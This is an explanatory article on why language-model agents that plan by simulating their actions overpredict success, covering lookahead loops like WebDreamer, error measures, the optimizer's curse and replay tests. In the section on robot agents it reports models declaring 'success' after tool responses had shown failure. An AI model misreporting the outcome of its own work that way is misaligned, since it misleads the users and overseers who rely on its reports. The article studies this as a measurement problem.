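# Optimism in language-model agents' simulations of their own actions

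## Planning by imagining outcomes, and what a false success is

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in some environment, such as a web browser, a file system or a simulated kitchen. Some of these agents choose by lookahead. Before acting, the model predicts what each of several candidate actions would lead to, and the program carries out the one with the best predicted result. The component that makes the predictions is called a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In the agents discussed here, the world model is usually a language model too, and the "next state" is a few sentences of text about a web page, a terminal or a room.

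A false success is a prediction that an action or plan will succeed when it actually fails, and a false failure is the reverse. Optimism is a tendency towards false successes. For example, a simulation might show a failing command working, include good results that no tool ever returned, or leave out an error. This matters because the agent chooses between candidate actions by comparing their simulated outcomes, so it can choose and carry out an action that looks good only in simulation.

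### How a tool-using agent works

Language models only produce text, so an agent needs a program that turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

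The Codex prompt also describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run, including its file permissions, network access and any folders the agent may write to. This covers only Codex's own shell tool. External tools that the user connects have their own restrictions, and the prompt might not describe them.

An agent that only runs this cycle finds out whether an action works by taking it. This carries little risk for most shell commands, but it is often risky on live websites. A site like Amazon offers many irreversible actions, such as submitting an order, so an agent can't try every branch and back out of the bad ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued for lookahead for this reason in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*

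Lookahead adds simulated steps to the cycle. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes an agent that, at each turn, picks an action a_t and a context for it, either the real environment E or the world model W. If the agent picks W, the program records a predicted state, S_pred = W(S_t, a_t), and the real state stays at S_t. If it picks E, the action runs and the real state changes. Both kinds of result go into one running record, each labeled with its context, and the model uses that record to pick the next action.

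### The lookahead loop, with WebDreamer as the example

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the simpler lookahead agents share a pattern, which they call propose–simulate–score. WebDreamer, the web agent that Gu and colleagues built in 2024, is an early and unusually well documented example.

1. Propose. From a screenshot of the current page, a language model samples several plausible next actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box. Another prompt then filters out candidates that look irrelevant to the task.
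2. Simulate. For each remaining candidate, a prompt presents the screenshot, any earlier actions and changes, and the proposed operation, with an instruction to describe what will change on the page. To look more than one step ahead, the model also proposes a follow-up action on the imagined page and the simulation repeats. The number of imagined steps is the horizon, H.
3. Score. A separate prompt presents the user's goal, the history and the imagined changes. The model answers whether they amount to success and, if they don't, whether they are on the right track. Success counts 1.0, on track 0.5 and anything else 0. WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations and scorings of the same candidate.
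4. Execute. The program carries out the first action of the highest-scoring candidate in the real browser, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

The agent chooses a_t = argmax score(sim(o_t, a)), where o_t is the current observation and a ranges over the candidates. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with three candidates: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The simulated paths that began with "Electronics" had an average score of 0.8, the highest of the three, so the agent clicked it.

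The wording of the prompts affects which errors get through. The simulation prompt has no field for the user's goal, which should limit wishful predictions, but it also doesn't mention failure. Its instruction is to describe "the new changes that will occur on the webpage after the operation is performed", so a click that does nothing would have to appear as an absence of change. Only the scoring prompt includes a warning that the imagined changes may be unfaithful and that some imagined actions may not exist on the real site. The scorer therefore has to catch false successes using only the simulator's text and the earlier screenshots.

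In WebDreamer's main configuration, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both simulated outcomes and scored them. Li and colleagues count using one language model in every role, with only the prompt changing, among the standard designs. This is easy to build, but the worry is that every role then has the same gaps in knowledge. A model that does not know a button requires a login will probably neither simulate the login page nor mark its absence as odd. Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller dedicated simulator, Dreamer-7B, on about 3.1 million page interactions. They removed failed interactions from the data before training, which presumably left the simulator with few examples of actions that do not work.

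Later agents run this loop at different points. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent drafts a whole series of tool calls against simulated responses and revises the draft until it looks viable before running it. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulates outcomes within its own reasoning text, without a separate prompt.

### A file move that cannot work

Suppose an agent has the task of moving report.pdf into a folder named archive. The account under which the agent runs may read archive but may not write to it. The loop might go like this, with a horizon of one step:

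| Candidate | Imagined result | Score | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the file into archive | The file now appears in archive | 1.0 | "Permission denied"; the file stays where it was |
| List the permissions of archive | The listing shows who may write there | 0.5 | The listing shows that this account may only read |
| Ask the owner for write access | The owner receives a request | 0.5 | The owner receives a request |

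The agent picks the move, and the move fails. Two of the three predictions were fine, and the wrong one decided the choice.

The error can take three forms in the simulated text, and they often occur together. The simulation may describe the wrong end state, with the file in archive. It may include an invented tool response, such as "1 file moved successfully", which would be wrong even about what success looks like, because the standard Unix move command prints nothing when it works. Or it may walk through the operation but omit the step where the operating system checks whether the account has permission to write to the folder. In that case nothing in the text is strictly false until the end, and a scorer that reads it for mistakes may find none.

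How avoidable the wrong prediction was depends on the prompt. If the prompt lists the writable folders, as Codex's can, and archive is missing from the list, then the simulation contradicts information in the prompt. If the prompt contains nothing about permissions, no simulator could determine whether the write will be refused, and the best available output would be a split prediction that gives some probability to a refusal. In both cases, a simulation that simply shows the file arriving counts as a false success. More careful reasoning could help in the first case, but in the second the agent would need to look at the folder.

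The false success in the table wastes only one command, but others can do more harm. An agent that plans a whole sequence in simulation might decide to copy the file to archive and then delete the original. If the copy fails and the agent runs the delete without reading the response to the copy, it deletes the only version.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a real case with the same structure. The task involved Postfix, a mail server that rejects unknown recipients before it consults its routing table. Before training on predicting environment responses, the model wrongly predicted that routing came before the recipient check, which implies that changing the routing table would be enough. It then explored fruitlessly until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that changing the table alone would fail, and it turned to the setting that controls the recipient check.

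### Optimism as a signed error

Let y = 1 if an action really succeeds and y = 0 if it fails, and let p be the predicted probability of success, or 1 or 0 if the simulator gives a flat verdict. The signed error is p − y, which is 1 − 0 = +1 for the file move and −1 for a false failure. Averaged over many actions, it equals the mean predicted success minus the real success rate, and a simulator is optimistic on those actions if this average is above zero. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this average overconfidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. When they had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether software patches would work, after seeing each patch, the estimates averaged 73% against a real success rate of 35%, a signed error of +38 points.

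An average can hide things, since false successes and false failures cancel. A two-by-two table keeps them apart. Here are invented results for a simulator A on 100 actions, of which 60 really succeed:

| Simulator A | Really succeeds | Really fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 56 | 16 | 72 |
| Predicted to fail | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (56 + 24) / 100 = 80%. Among actions that really fail, the false-success rate is the share that the simulator predicted would succeed, 16 / 40 = 40%. Among actions that really succeed, the false-failure rate is the share that it predicted would fail, 4 / 60 ≈ 7%.

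Now let a simulator B make 4 false successes and 16 false failures on the same 100 actions.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-success rate | 40% | 10% |
| False-failure rate | 7% | 27% |
| Mean signed error | +12 points | −12 points |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish A from B, but an agent that relied on A would keep running commands that fail, while one that relied on B would pass over commands that work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training raised its own model's accuracy in predicting terminal responses from 69.9% to 78.3%. This figure does not show whether the remaining errors, about a fifth of predictions, lean towards success.

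The false-success rate also differs from the share of approved actions that fail, which is what an agent encounters in practice. For simulator A that share is 16 / 72, or 22%. It depends heavily on how many of the candidate actions would really succeed. If only 10 of the 100 actions succeeded and A's two error rates stayed the same, A would approve about 9 of the 10 good actions and 36 of the 90 bad ones, and 79% of what it approved would fail. So a simulator that looks tolerable on easy tasks can be a poor guide on hard ones, even if its error rates don't change.

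### Errors that resemble false success

Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy over the steps of a simulation. Chu and colleagues distinguish a predictor, which handles one step, from a simulator, which chains many steps together and is therefore subject to drift. If each imagined step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step simulation is right throughout only about 60% of the time. Drift isn't inherently biased in either direction, so after ten steps the imagined file system may lack a file that exists or contain one that doesn't. The file move goes wrong at the first step, before errors could accumulate.

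The two problems can make each other worse, though. When Gu and colleagues extended WebDreamer's horizon from one step to two and three, its advantage shrank. They traced this mainly to the imagined follow-up actions, which often seemed useful for the task even when the predicted page did not offer them. These errors made paths from quite different starting actions all look somewhat correct, so the scores separated them less well.

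An agent can also report success after acting, when the real tool responses are already in its prompt. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) measured this with language models controlling a simulated robot in a two-room household. The models used tools for looking, moving, grabbing and placing, which returned an explicit failure message when an action did not work. The model finished by calling a tool to report "success" or "failure". The paper calls this reported status the believed success and compares it with the positions of the objects in the simulation.

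On the task of swapping a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 runs but reported success in all of them. It therefore reported success in about 75 runs where the swap had not happened, a false-success rate of 100% if that measure is applied here. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of 81 runs and Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% of 320, and both reported success after some, but not all, of their failures. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 of its runs, so it had no failures to misreport. Every run began from the same layout, and the DeepSeek model was a heavily compressed copy, so these results are weak evidence about other tasks or the full DeepSeek model.

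These reports resemble the file move but have a different source. The robot's final report was wrong about events that had already happened and that the tool responses had described, whereas a false success in lookahead is wrong about an action that hasn't been tried yet. A false report can still lead to a false prediction in a later run. Shaji and colleagues stored the reports in a memory that later runs could search, labelled with the model's own verdict, and they suspect that mislabelled failures explain why Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew.

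### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two separate properties researchers use to judge probabilities from a simulator or scorer. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If ten file operations each have a stated 70% chance of success and seven succeed, the estimates are calibrated. If only four succeed, the estimates are 30 points too high.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bands by stated probability and averages the absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the real success rate in each band, giving more weight to fuller bands. The Brier score, another common measure, averages (p − y)². Neither shows whether predictions are too high or too low. Predicting 80% gives a calibration error of 20 points whether 60% or 100% of attempts succeed. *OptimismBench* (2026) criticizes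 existing evaluations for ignoring direction and proposes asking the model to estimate the probabilities of success and failure separately for each scenario. Consistent estimates add up to 100%, and the test treats a systematic departure from that total as a directional bias. This detects inconsistent estimates, but it would miss a model that gives 90% for success and 10% for failure on a task that always fails, so it can't replace a comparison with real outcomes.

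Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three actions that succeed have estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two that fail have 0.8 and 0.3. The success has the higher estimate in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

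A scorer can be well calibrated but rank actions poorly, or the reverse. If 60% of actions succeed, a scorer that gives every action a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between them. A scorer that gives every success 95% and every failure 85% ranks them correctly but is badly optimistic about the failures.

Robot world models can predict success for actions that fail. In one *MiraBench* (2026) episode, the robot actually fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean video of the carton going up, even though its instruction specified the failure. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested a released model that assigns a value to each sequence of robot actions. They counted any value above 0.5 as a prediction of success and ran every sequence in a physics simulation to learn its real outcome. On one suite of tasks,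 the model predicted success for 79% of 484 failing sequences and failure for 31% of 1,196 successful ones. On another suite, its false-success rate was only 2.5%, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of the successful sequences. (Xu and colleagues call this last figure the false-positive rate, because their detector looks for failures.) Overall accuracy works out to about 55% on the first suite and 51% on the second, and the AUROC was 0.50 and 0.48. The model could not distinguish successful sequences from failing ones on either suite, and its rates of false success differed because its values fell mostly above the threshold on the first and below it on the second.

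When an agent picks the best of several candidate actions, their ranking matters more than their absolute scores. Adding twenty points to every score would not change which candidate it picks, though it would affect whether the agent acts at all, stops, or asks for help. Optimism harms the choice when it inflates some scores more than others, for example the file move's but not the permission listing's. Even a scorer that is unbiased on average is exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated.

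Ranking tests also need care, because they can miss optimism. To select among versions of Dreamer-7B, Gu and colleagues checked whether the simulator helped the scorer rank a known correct action above wrong ones, counting ties as correct. With GPT-4o as the simulator, 87% of pairs passed, but a simulator so optimistic that every action scored 1.0 would have passed on every pair.

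## Theory: how choosing among imagined plans magnifies optimism

An agent that compares plans by simulation has an estimate for each plan, which splits into three parts:

V_i = v_i + b_i + e_i

Here v_i is the true value of plan i, such as its chance of success, b_i is bias and e_i is noise. Noise varies between runs of the simulator on the same plan and averages zero, while bias stays the same. If a simulator shows the impossible file move working in nine runs out of ten, its estimate averages 0.9, but the true value is 0. The bias is therefore 0.9, and the variation between runs is noise.

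### Noise and the optimizer's curse

Noise makes the chosen plan look too good even when there is no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, the formal comparison of options by their estimated value. Suppose two plans have the same true value, and the noise in each estimate is independent and normal with standard deviation s. The agent picks the higher estimate, so its error is the larger of e_1 and e_2, which equals (e_1 + e_2)/2 + |e_1 − e_2|/2. The first term averages zero. The difference e_1 − e_2 is normal with standard deviation s√2, so half its absolute value averages s/√π, or about 0.56s. For n plans, the chance that every estimate falls below some value x is the single-plan chance raised to the power n, and the average of the maximum follows from that. This table gives Smith and Winkler's results for equal plans, with the case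 of v = 0.5 and s = 0.1 worked out:

| Number of plans | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the winner's estimate | 0 | 0.56s | 1.16s | 1.54s |
| Winner's average estimate if v = 0.5 and s = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The curse doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on equal plans. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the chosen plan c and the truly best plan t. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so V_c ≥ V_t, and t is truly best, so v_c ≤ v_t. Therefore V_c − v_c ≥ V_t − v_t. If the estimates are unbiased, the right side averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more. The size of the effect depends on the distribution. A chance of success can't exceed 1, so if ten plans each have a true chance of 0.95, none can be overestimated by more than 0.05.

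Comparing more plans can still help. Suppose the true values of ten plans vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in the agent's estimates has the same standard deviation. The highest estimate then averages 0.72, while the true value of the plan it belongs to averages 0.61. That is better than the 0.50 from a random pick, but the predicted gain is twice the real one. If the plans hardly differ in true value, only the predicted gain grows as the agent considers more of them. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports this pattern for language models choosing moves in the board game Diplomacy.

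The curse is smaller when the plans' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. They later corrected their original figures for this case (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When Δ equals one standard deviation of the noise, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations and the best option wins 73% of the time. When Δ is two standard deviations, the excess falls to 0.21 and the best option wins 92% of the time.

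The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent then picks a plan with an estimate that is too high. If the errors always coincide, the chosen plan's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Shared errors are probably common in lookahead, because one language model simulates every plan from the same prompt. If the simulations wrongly treat the user as logged in, the estimates rise for every plan that needs a login. The figures in the table are therefore likely to be too large for many agents.

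Looking further ahead, by contrast, increases the overestimate. If an agent considers five first actions and keeps the best of five follow-ups for each, it has compared 25 plans, and with independent noise the winner's estimate is too high by about 1.97s. Averaging several simulations of each plan, as in WebDreamer, reduces the noise but not the errors that all the simulations share. With four independent simulations per plan, s halves, and the best of ten equal plans looks like 0.58 instead of 0.65.

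### Bias and the order of plans

Let m be the simulator's false-success rate. If the simulator makes no false failures, a plan with a true success chance of p gets an average estimate of

p + (1 − p)m

because all real successes count as successes, and so does a fraction m of the failures. Consider a stronger plan with a true chance of 0.7 and a weaker one with 0.4.

| Case | Estimate for the stronger plan | Estimate for the weaker plan | Choice |
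|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.70 | 0.40 | Stronger |
| m = 0.8 for both | 0.94 | 0.88 | Stronger |
| m = 0.3 for the stronger, 0.9 for the weaker | 0.79 | 0.94 | Weaker |
| m = 0.8 for both, payoffs of 1 and 1.3 | 0.94 | 1.14 | Weaker |

When m is the same for both plans, their order doesn't change, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, so noise can more easily reverse the order. Suppose each simulation returns success or failure, and the agent compares the two plans' simulated success rates. With m = 0.8, it needs about nine times as many simulations per plan to rank them as reliably as it would without bias.

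False failures narrow the gap further. If f is the false-failure rate, the gap between two estimates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. For the robot world model that Xu and colleagues tested, m was 0.79 and f was 0.31 on the first suite of tasks, so the multiplier was about −0.1. Repeating the simulations would not make such verdicts useful for choosing between plans.

When m differs between plans, the simulator can rank the weaker plan above the stronger one. It catches a fraction 1 − m of each plan's real failures. The weaker plan fails twice as often (60% against 30%), so it gets the higher estimate whenever its 1 − m is less than half the stronger plan's. In the third row of the table, the simulator catches 70% of the stronger plan's failures and 10% of the weaker plan's. This seems a realistic worry for tool use, since a model may predict well how a common command fails but have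 no information about the permissions on a particular server. Choosing the highest estimate then favours the actions whose failures the simulator is least able to predict.

Differences in bias between plans act like noise that repeated simulation doesn't average out. If the biases have standard deviation s_b and the agent averages k simulations of each plan, the effective noise is √(s_b² + s²/k). With s_b and s both 0.1, the best-looking of ten equally good plans is overestimated by about 0.22 after one simulation of each and by about 0.15 after a hundred.

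When payoffs differ, an agent can choose the worse plan even if m is the same for every plan. In the last row of the table, the weaker plan pays 1.3 if it works and the stronger one pays 1, so their real expected payoffs are 0.52 and 0.70. Without bias, the agent would choose the weaker plan only if it paid more than 1.75 times as much as the stronger one. With m = 0.8, the threshold falls to 1.07, so the agent chooses the weaker plan. A uniformly optimistic simulator therefore pushes an agent towards plans with higher payoffs but lower chances of success.

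A simulator's accuracy does not determine whether it will pick the right action. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in predicting what follows an action can reverse the order of nearly tied actions, while a model that is completely wrong about what follows can still value every plan correctly. It also proves that one plan's real advantage over another is at least the predicted advantage minus the size of the error in each estimate. With m = 0.8, the stronger plan's predicted advantage is 0.06 and the errors are 0.24 and 0.48, so this lower bound is negative and does not show which plan is better, even though the choice is right. Some agents penalize uncertainty before comparing plans, based on similar reasoning.

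### Decisions that depend on the level

An agent also has to decide whether to act at all, and a uniform bias can make that decision wrong even if it doesn't change which plan ranks first. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth −4, perhaps because a failed plan overwrites a file. Acting has positive expected value only if the chance of success is above 0.8. The stronger plan has a true chance of 0.7 and an expected value of −0.5, so the agent should stop or look for a better plan. At m = 0.8, however, the agent estimates a 0.94 chance of success and an expected value of +0.70, so it goes ahead.

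The same estimate can keep the agent from asking for help. If its program has it ask the user whenever predicted success is below 0.8, it will not ask about either plan, although it should ask about both. The estimate can also lead the agent to skip a useful backup. Suppose making the backup lowers the payoff by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 1 if the plan fails. The backup is worth making at the real failure rate of 30%, but not at the predicted rate of 6%. A quick check, such as listing a folder's permissions, seems just as pointless when the simulator gives the move a 94% chance of success.

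### Wider search with a noisy scorer

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to beam search, a way of solving a problem in written steps. The program keeps k partial solutions, where k is the beam width. It has a language model write k continuations of each, scores all n = k² candidates and keeps the best k. The candidates are reasoning steps, not simulated actions, but the program selects among noisy scores as a lookahead agent does.

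Their analysis assumes one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Their main lemma is that, for large n, the best score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. The correct candidate has no such bonus, because its score is a single draw. The bonus equals Δ when the number of candidates reaches

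n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

and the critical beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. If Δ equals σ, the critical width is 1, which means no search. If Δ is 2.33σ it is 4, and if Δ is 3σ it is 9. The exponential makes a better scorer far more valuable than a wider search.

The formula is rough at small widths. For the 15 wrong candidates at width 4, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, but the true average maximum of 15 normal draws is about 1.74σ, so the critical width is too low. Dalal and colleagues describe it as a conservative bound, but for other reasons. A more serious problem is their conclusion that search beyond this width should do worse than a single sample. Under their own assumptions, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so at any one step the top-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be correct as one drawn at random from the same pool. The lemma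 supports only the claim that search helps less than the scores suggest.

Search can do harm if some candidates have noisier scores than others. Suppose an agent knows that one plan works 60% of the time, and compares it with plans that work 50% of the time but whose estimated success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one such rival, the agent wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten, at least one looks better than the known plan 82% of the time. Search can also do harm if the scorer favours wrong answers.

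The experiments used three models of seven to eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, at beam widths from 1 to 4. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable the model finds its own text. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step is correct. This table shows accuracy without search and at width 4:

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
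|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The gains with the trained scorer are fairly convincing, at least for Llama and Mistral. The losses with perplexity are less convincing, since both are under two standard errors. In 44% of the 2,770 perplexity-based selections that Dalal and colleagues examined in one subject, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other. In one case, a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. They had no direct measurement of Δ or σ and inferred the critical widths from the accuracy results, so the experiments are consistent with the formula but don't really test it. They also did not find the width at which the reward model stops helping, since accuracy was highest at 4, the largest width they ran.

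### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) points out that an agent also selects on noisy estimates when it repeatedly edits its own prompt and keeps the best-scoring version. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, a program scores them on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher. Because the scores come from real test results rather than simulation, the loop shows what selection does when the estimates start out unbiased.

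In Hu and Tang's model, the measured gain of the best of K versions exceeds its real gain by (1 − h)wκ on average. The spread of measured gains within a round is w, the share of their variance that reflects real differences is h, and the average maximum of K standard normal draws is κ, which is about 1.03 for K = 4. In the earlier example of ten plans, where noise and real variation were equal, h = 0.5. The formula applies when the test set is fresh, and it describes the best version before the loop decides whether to keep it.

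Keeping only the changes that appear to help makes the error in their measured gains larger. Suppose a change actually lowers performance by e, and the noise in its measured gain has standard deviation e. The change still appears to help 16% of the time, and its measured gain then averages about 0.5e. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposed change is equally harmful and each round uses a fresh test set, performance falls steadily while every accepted change shows a measured gain.

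They then ran a pre-registered study of four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each, and measured real accuracy on 600 separate questions. The final selection score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the selection score rose 12.5 points with 16 questions, while real accuracy changed by −0.6 points (standard error 0.7). The steady decline in real accuracy described in the proof therefore did not clearly appear, although accuracy on this task had seemed to fall in an earlier exploratory run.

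The proof does not cover loops like this one, which reuse their test questions. A version that won partly by luck is hard for later versions to beat, which may block real improvements as well as harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but they did not isolate it. They found the same false gains in GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts. Starting from a strong program and using 16 validation questions, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

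Testing the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve complete runs. Hu and Tang did not test agents that use tools, whose results vary more from run to run.

### False failures and missing feedback

Real feedback corrects a simulator's optimistic errors more reliably than its pessimistic ones. When an agent tries the file move that the simulator wrongly approved, the agent's record shows the response "Permission denied". If the simulator instead wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent asks the owner for access without trying the move, so its record never shows that the move would have worked.

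*Dual-Frontier* contains a proof of a version of this. The agent starts in state s and takes two actions. The first leads to a good state, g, or a bad state, b, and the second earns a reward c in g and nothing in b. There are three possible first actions:

| First action | Real chance of reaching g | Chance in the agent's world model |
|---|---|---|
| a_0 | 0 | 0 |
| a_1 | 1 − λ/c, where λ is unknown and lies between 0 and c | 0 |
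| a_2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's planner compares only a_0 and a_1 and breaks ties in favour of a_0. Since the world model predicts failure for everything, the agent always takes a_0, lands in b and earns nothing, when it could have earned c. With a perfect world model, the same planner would choose a_1 and earn c − λ on average, so c − λ of the loss is due to the world model. The other λ is due to the planner, which never considers a_2.

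Watching this agent cannot reveal the split, because its record is the same for every value of λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that any estimate of the planner's share must be wrong by at least c/2 on average for some value of λ, even after infinitely many episodes. Checking the world model's predictions against the record also finds no errors, because the model is perfectly accurate about everything the agent does. In an experiment with 400 pairs of artificial worlds that differed only in an action the agent had not tried, attribution from the record alone was right 50.25% of the time, about the same as chance. With targeted trials of that action, it was right every time.

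The proof assumes that the agent never explores, its planner is fixed, and its world model does not change. An agent that sometimes tried a_1 would eventually learn its success rate, and a world model that learned from similar actions might revise its prediction. The theorem concerns how to assign blame for a loss, but the construction also shows that a false prediction of failure can last indefinitely.

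In the reverse of this example, the world model predicts g for every action. The agent again takes a_0 because of the tie, and its first episode contradicts the prediction. If it updated the estimate for a_0, it would try a_1 next. Some learning algorithms deliberately start every untried action with a high estimate so that the agent explores. This leads to a series of real failures, which may be acceptable in a game but not when the action deletes the only copy of a file. Correcting the estimate also requires the agent to read the outcome properly, and the robot agents that Shaji and colleagues tested sometimes reported success after tool responses had shown a failure.

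Missing feedback can also make a simulator look more optimistic in an agent's log than it is. Simulator B in the earlier example was pessimistic, with a mean signed error of −12 points over 100 actions. It approved 48 of them, and 4 of those failed. If the agent ran only the approved actions, its log would show 100% predicted success against 92% real success, a signed error of +8 points. The log would omit the 16 good actions that B rejected. When a simulator predicts only success or failure, a log of approved actions can contain false successes but never false failures, so any simulator that approves some actions that fail will look optimistic. Measuring the false-failure rate requires running the rejected actions too.

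## Replay tests: plans that succeed in imagination and fail in execution

A replay test measures optimism over whole plans. An agent works through a task in a simulated environment, where a world model predicts the result of each action. The experimenters then run the same actions in the same order in the real environment and compare the results. They replay runs that failed in simulation as well as those that succeeded, so the test also finds false failures, meaning plans that fail in simulation but work in reality. An agent's own log omits these.

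### Three success rates and one ratio

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *From Word to World*, which came before the survey of text world models by the same two lead authors. It uses three success rates:

- Real is the share of tasks that the agent solves when it acts in the real environment.
- WM is the share that it solves inside the world model.
- W2R, short for "world model to real", is the share that its actions from the simulated runs solve when the experimenters replay them in the real environment.

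The consistency ratio is W2R / Real. A ratio of 1 means that plans made inside the simulation do as well as the agent does when it acts for real. The ratio can exceed 1.

In the file-move example, an agent in the real environment gets "Permission denied", asks the owner for access and then finishes the task. In an optimistic simulation, the move succeeds immediately and the agent stops. The replay therefore contains only the move, which fails. This task counts as a success for Real and WM and as a failure for W2R.

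The difference WM − W2R measures how much the simulation overstated the success of plans, which the consistency ratio can't do because it leaves out WM. This difference is the mean signed error defined earlier, applied to whole plans instead of single actions, and it gives a lower limit on the share of plans that are false successes. GPT-4-turbo, one of the agents that Li and colleagues tested, had success rates of 36.8% (Real), 50.0% (WM) and 36.6% (W2R) in a simulated science lab. Its consistency ratio was 0.99, even though the simulation overstated the success rate of its plans by 13 percentage points.

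*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio and adds a pairwise one, the share of tasks solved in the real run that the replay also solves. When the agent Qwen3-8B shopped in a simulated online store, it solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real run and 24 in the replay, a consistency ratio of 0.83. Although the totals were close, only 10 tasks were solved in both runs, a pairwise ratio of 0.34.

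### Trained simulators in four text worlds

Li and Wang's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict the environment's next response. They trained it on GPT-4o's runs, including the failures, with 40,000 from each of three structured worlds and 70,000 from WebShop, a web store where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The structured worlds were ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures with locked doors and hidden objects). For ALFWorld and SciWorld, the fine-tuned model also received a full description of the starting state, which the agent did not have.

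Seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, then worked in the real and simulated versions. These are the averages:

| Environment | Real | WM | W2R | Consistency ratio | WM − W2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | −1.0 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | +1.0 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | +8.3 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | +1.7 |

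The ratios of 96%, 91% and 92% in the structured worlds are good evidence that a trained simulator can support plans of many steps. But they are averages over agents, and some agents did much worse. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini solved every task in simulation but only 69% in replay, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 100% to 76%. Three of the other five agents lost nothing. In SciWorld, errors in opposite directions cancelled in the average. GPT-4-turbo's plans scored 13 points higher in simulation than in replay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 12 points lower.

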